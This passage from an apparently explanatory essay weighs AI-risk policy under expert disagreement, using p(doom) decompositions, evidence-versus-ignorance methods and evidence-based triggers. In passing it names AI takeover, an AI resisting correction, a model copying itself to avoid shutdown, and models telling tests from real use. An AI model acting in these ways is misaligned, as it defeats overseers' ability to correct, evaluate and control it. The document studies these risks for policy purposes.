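At a risk aversion of 2, Jones accepts a risk more than 4,000 times as high as Growiec and Prettner do, mainly because the value of staying alive differs between their models. Jones sets a year of life equal to six years of an average person's consumption, to match the value of life that governments use. Growiec and Prettner's results at this risk aversion imply that a year of life is worth about 47,000 years of consumption. Few people behave as if that were true, so their figure of 0.001% for acceptable risk is a poor guide to policy.

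Medical benefits from AI can also reverse the decision. With a risk aversion of 2 and no medical benefits, Jones's limit on acceptable risk is 4.9%, which would rule out developing AI under the linear pool but allow it under the logarithmic pool. If AI halves the death rate, the limit rises to 29%, and even the alarmed expert's estimate of 20% would be acceptable. Giving more weight to future generations doesn't settle the question, because AI could either prevent them from existing or give them much longer lives.

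Growiec and Prettner also show what a single p(doom) can hide. They split it into four probabilities: that AI able to do all human work arrives (p₁), that it takes over the main decisions (p₂), that its goals are misaligned from the start (p₃), and that an initially well-aligned AI later goes wrong and resists correction (p₄). The total is

p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

If all four probabilities are 50%, p(doom) is 19%. It is about 20% if such AI is certain to arrive, takeover and early misalignment each have a 30% chance, and p₄ is 50%. In the first case, such AI has a 50% chance of never arriving, so there may be no great benefits to give up. In the second, it certainly arrives, and most of the risk comes from a takeover that people might prevent. Two experts who agree on 20% could therefore reasonably support different policies.

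### Measures that help whoever is right

Some precautions are worth taking whichever of these estimates is right. If better cybersecurity in hospitals prevents enough ordinary attacks to save more than it costs, it is worth paying for even if the risk from AI is zero.

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor list measures they hope both camps can support, including research on AI risks, early warning systems, compulsory accident reporting, whistleblower protection and more technical expertise in government. In 2026 they added better screening of orders for synthetic DNA, which would make biological attacks harder with or without AI. RAND, a research organisation, suggests that countries and companies that manage AI's risks well would suffer less disruption and could therefore overtake rivals that adopted it earlier.

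Releasing powerful models openly does not fit this description. It would help if the main dangers are monopoly and misuse by a few, but it could make a superintelligence impossible to control. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge this conflict but still recommend cautiously promoting open models for now. An alarmed expert has good reason to disagree, because nobody can take back a model once people have downloaded it.

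The measures that everyone can accept may also be too weak. Screening DNA orders does little about an AI system that resists correction, and accident reports come too late if the first serious accident kills everyone. Governments have been slow to adopt even these measures. Kapoor and Narayanan blame this partly on the number of agencies and organisations that have to cooperate, whereas an American president can impose some restrictions alone.

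### Separating evidence from ignorance

An estimate of 20% could come from someone who has studied strong evidence on both sides, or from someone who has almost no evidence. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), published by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, recommends methods that distinguish these two cases. It gives the example of a six-sided die of which you have seen only three sides, one with a star and two blank.

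You can be sure of only one star, so your "Belief" in rolling a star is 1/6. Up to four sides could have stars, so the "Plausibility" of rolling a star is 4/6. If you assume that the hidden sides resemble the ones you have seen, the probability of rolling a star is 1/3. With no hidden sides, all three numbers would be the same.

The difference matters if you have to bet. If a star wins $60, a ticket is worth buying for less than $10 whatever is on the hidden sides, and never worth buying for more than $40. Between those prices, it makes sense to look at another side first if you can.

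For AI, Lohn suggests dividing each expert's view into evidence for catastrophe, evidence against it and ignorance. Belief is the first part, and Plausibility is everything except the evidence against. The probability is the evidence for catastrophe divided by the evidence on both sides. The invented experts could then have the same Belief:

| | Evidence for catastrophe | Evidence against | Ignorance | Plausibility | Probability |
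| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sceptic | 0.05% | 49.95% | 50% | 50.05% | 0.1% |
| Alarmed expert | 0.05% | 0.2% | 99.75% | 99.8% | 20% |

If these were their real views, they would agree about how strong the case for catastrophe is but disagree about whether anyone has good evidence of safety, and a decision-maker could ask the sceptic for that evidence. To find out whether experts hold such views, Lohn recommends asking them how probable a catastrophe is, how strong the evidence for it is, and how strong the evidence against it is.

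The method is less helpful for combining experts. Lohn takes two experts, one 15% certain of catastrophe and the other 20%. If both treat the rest as unknown, their combined Belief is 32%, because only 85% × 80%, or 68%, remains unknown. If they instead assign the rest to safety, they agree on catastrophe with a weight of 15% × 20%, or 3%, and on safety with 85% × 80%, or 68%. The remaining 29% is conflict. Yager's rule treats the conflict as ignorance, which leaves Belief at 3% and Plausibility at 32%. Dempster's rule discards the conflict and rescales the rest, which raises Belief to 4.2%. Both rules assume that the experts have independent evidence, which AI experts mostly lack.

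Lohn accepts that the rules can give strange results and that experts would still be guessing, in a way they have less practice with than estimating probabilities. A government must still decide what to fund. His questions are most useful for identifying when an estimate mostly reflects ignorance, because more research may then be worth its cost.

### Buying information and agreeing on triggers

The value of that research depends on whether it could change the decision. If each invented expert is equally likely to be right, taking the $50,000 precaution now gains an average of 10% × 10.05% − 0.5% = 0.505% of L. If a study could first reveal which expert was right, the government would take the precaution only if the alarmed expert was right, because only that expert's estimate is above the 5% threshold. The average gain would then be ½ × (10% × 20% − 0.5%) = 0.75% of L. The study is therefore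 worth up to the difference, which is 0.245% of L, or $24,500 a person.

Real tests are weaker. A test that favoured the correct expert by 4 to 1 would leave the linear pool at either 4.08% or 16.02%. The government would take the precaution only at 16.02%, and the test would be worth about $4,600 a person. The same test would be worth nothing for the $10,000 precaution, because both results are above its 1% threshold and the government should go ahead either way.

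Waiting for an answer can also make a precaution less effective. Even if the study is free and certain to identify the right expert, waiting is better than acting now only if the $50,000 precaution would still remove at least 7.6% of the risk afterwards. If the delay reduced r from 10% to 5%, acting now would be better, even though the money might be wasted.

Bengio and colleagues call this problem the "evidence dilemma". Governments that act too early may entrench measures that don't work, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed. The dilemma is worst for precautions that are expensive, hard to repeal and useless if adopted late.

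One way to ease the disagreement is to agree in advance on what evidence would trigger a precaution. For example, a law could require developers to stop training more capable systems if independent testers find that a model can copy itself and avoid shutdown. Suppose the alarmed expert puts the chance of such a finding within five years at 80% and the sceptic puts it at 5%. A reader who started with equal weights should raise the linear pool from 10.05% to 18.8% if testers make the finding, and lower it to 3.6% if they don't. For the precaution with a 5% threshold, the trigger would lead to the right decision either way, because 18.8% is above the threshold and 3.6% is below it. The sceptic also expects to lose little by supporting the trigger, since they think it will probably never be met.

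Twelve companies published or updated plans in 2025 for managing the risks of more capable models. Most such commitments are voluntary, however, and a company racing its competitors has a strong reason to weaken a trigger it is about to reach. Bengio and colleagues also warn that models have become better at telling tests from real use, so testers could miss a dangerous ability. A trigger is therefore safer if it also applies when testers can't rule the ability out. The sceptic will find that version harder to accept, because it could halt development without proof of danger.
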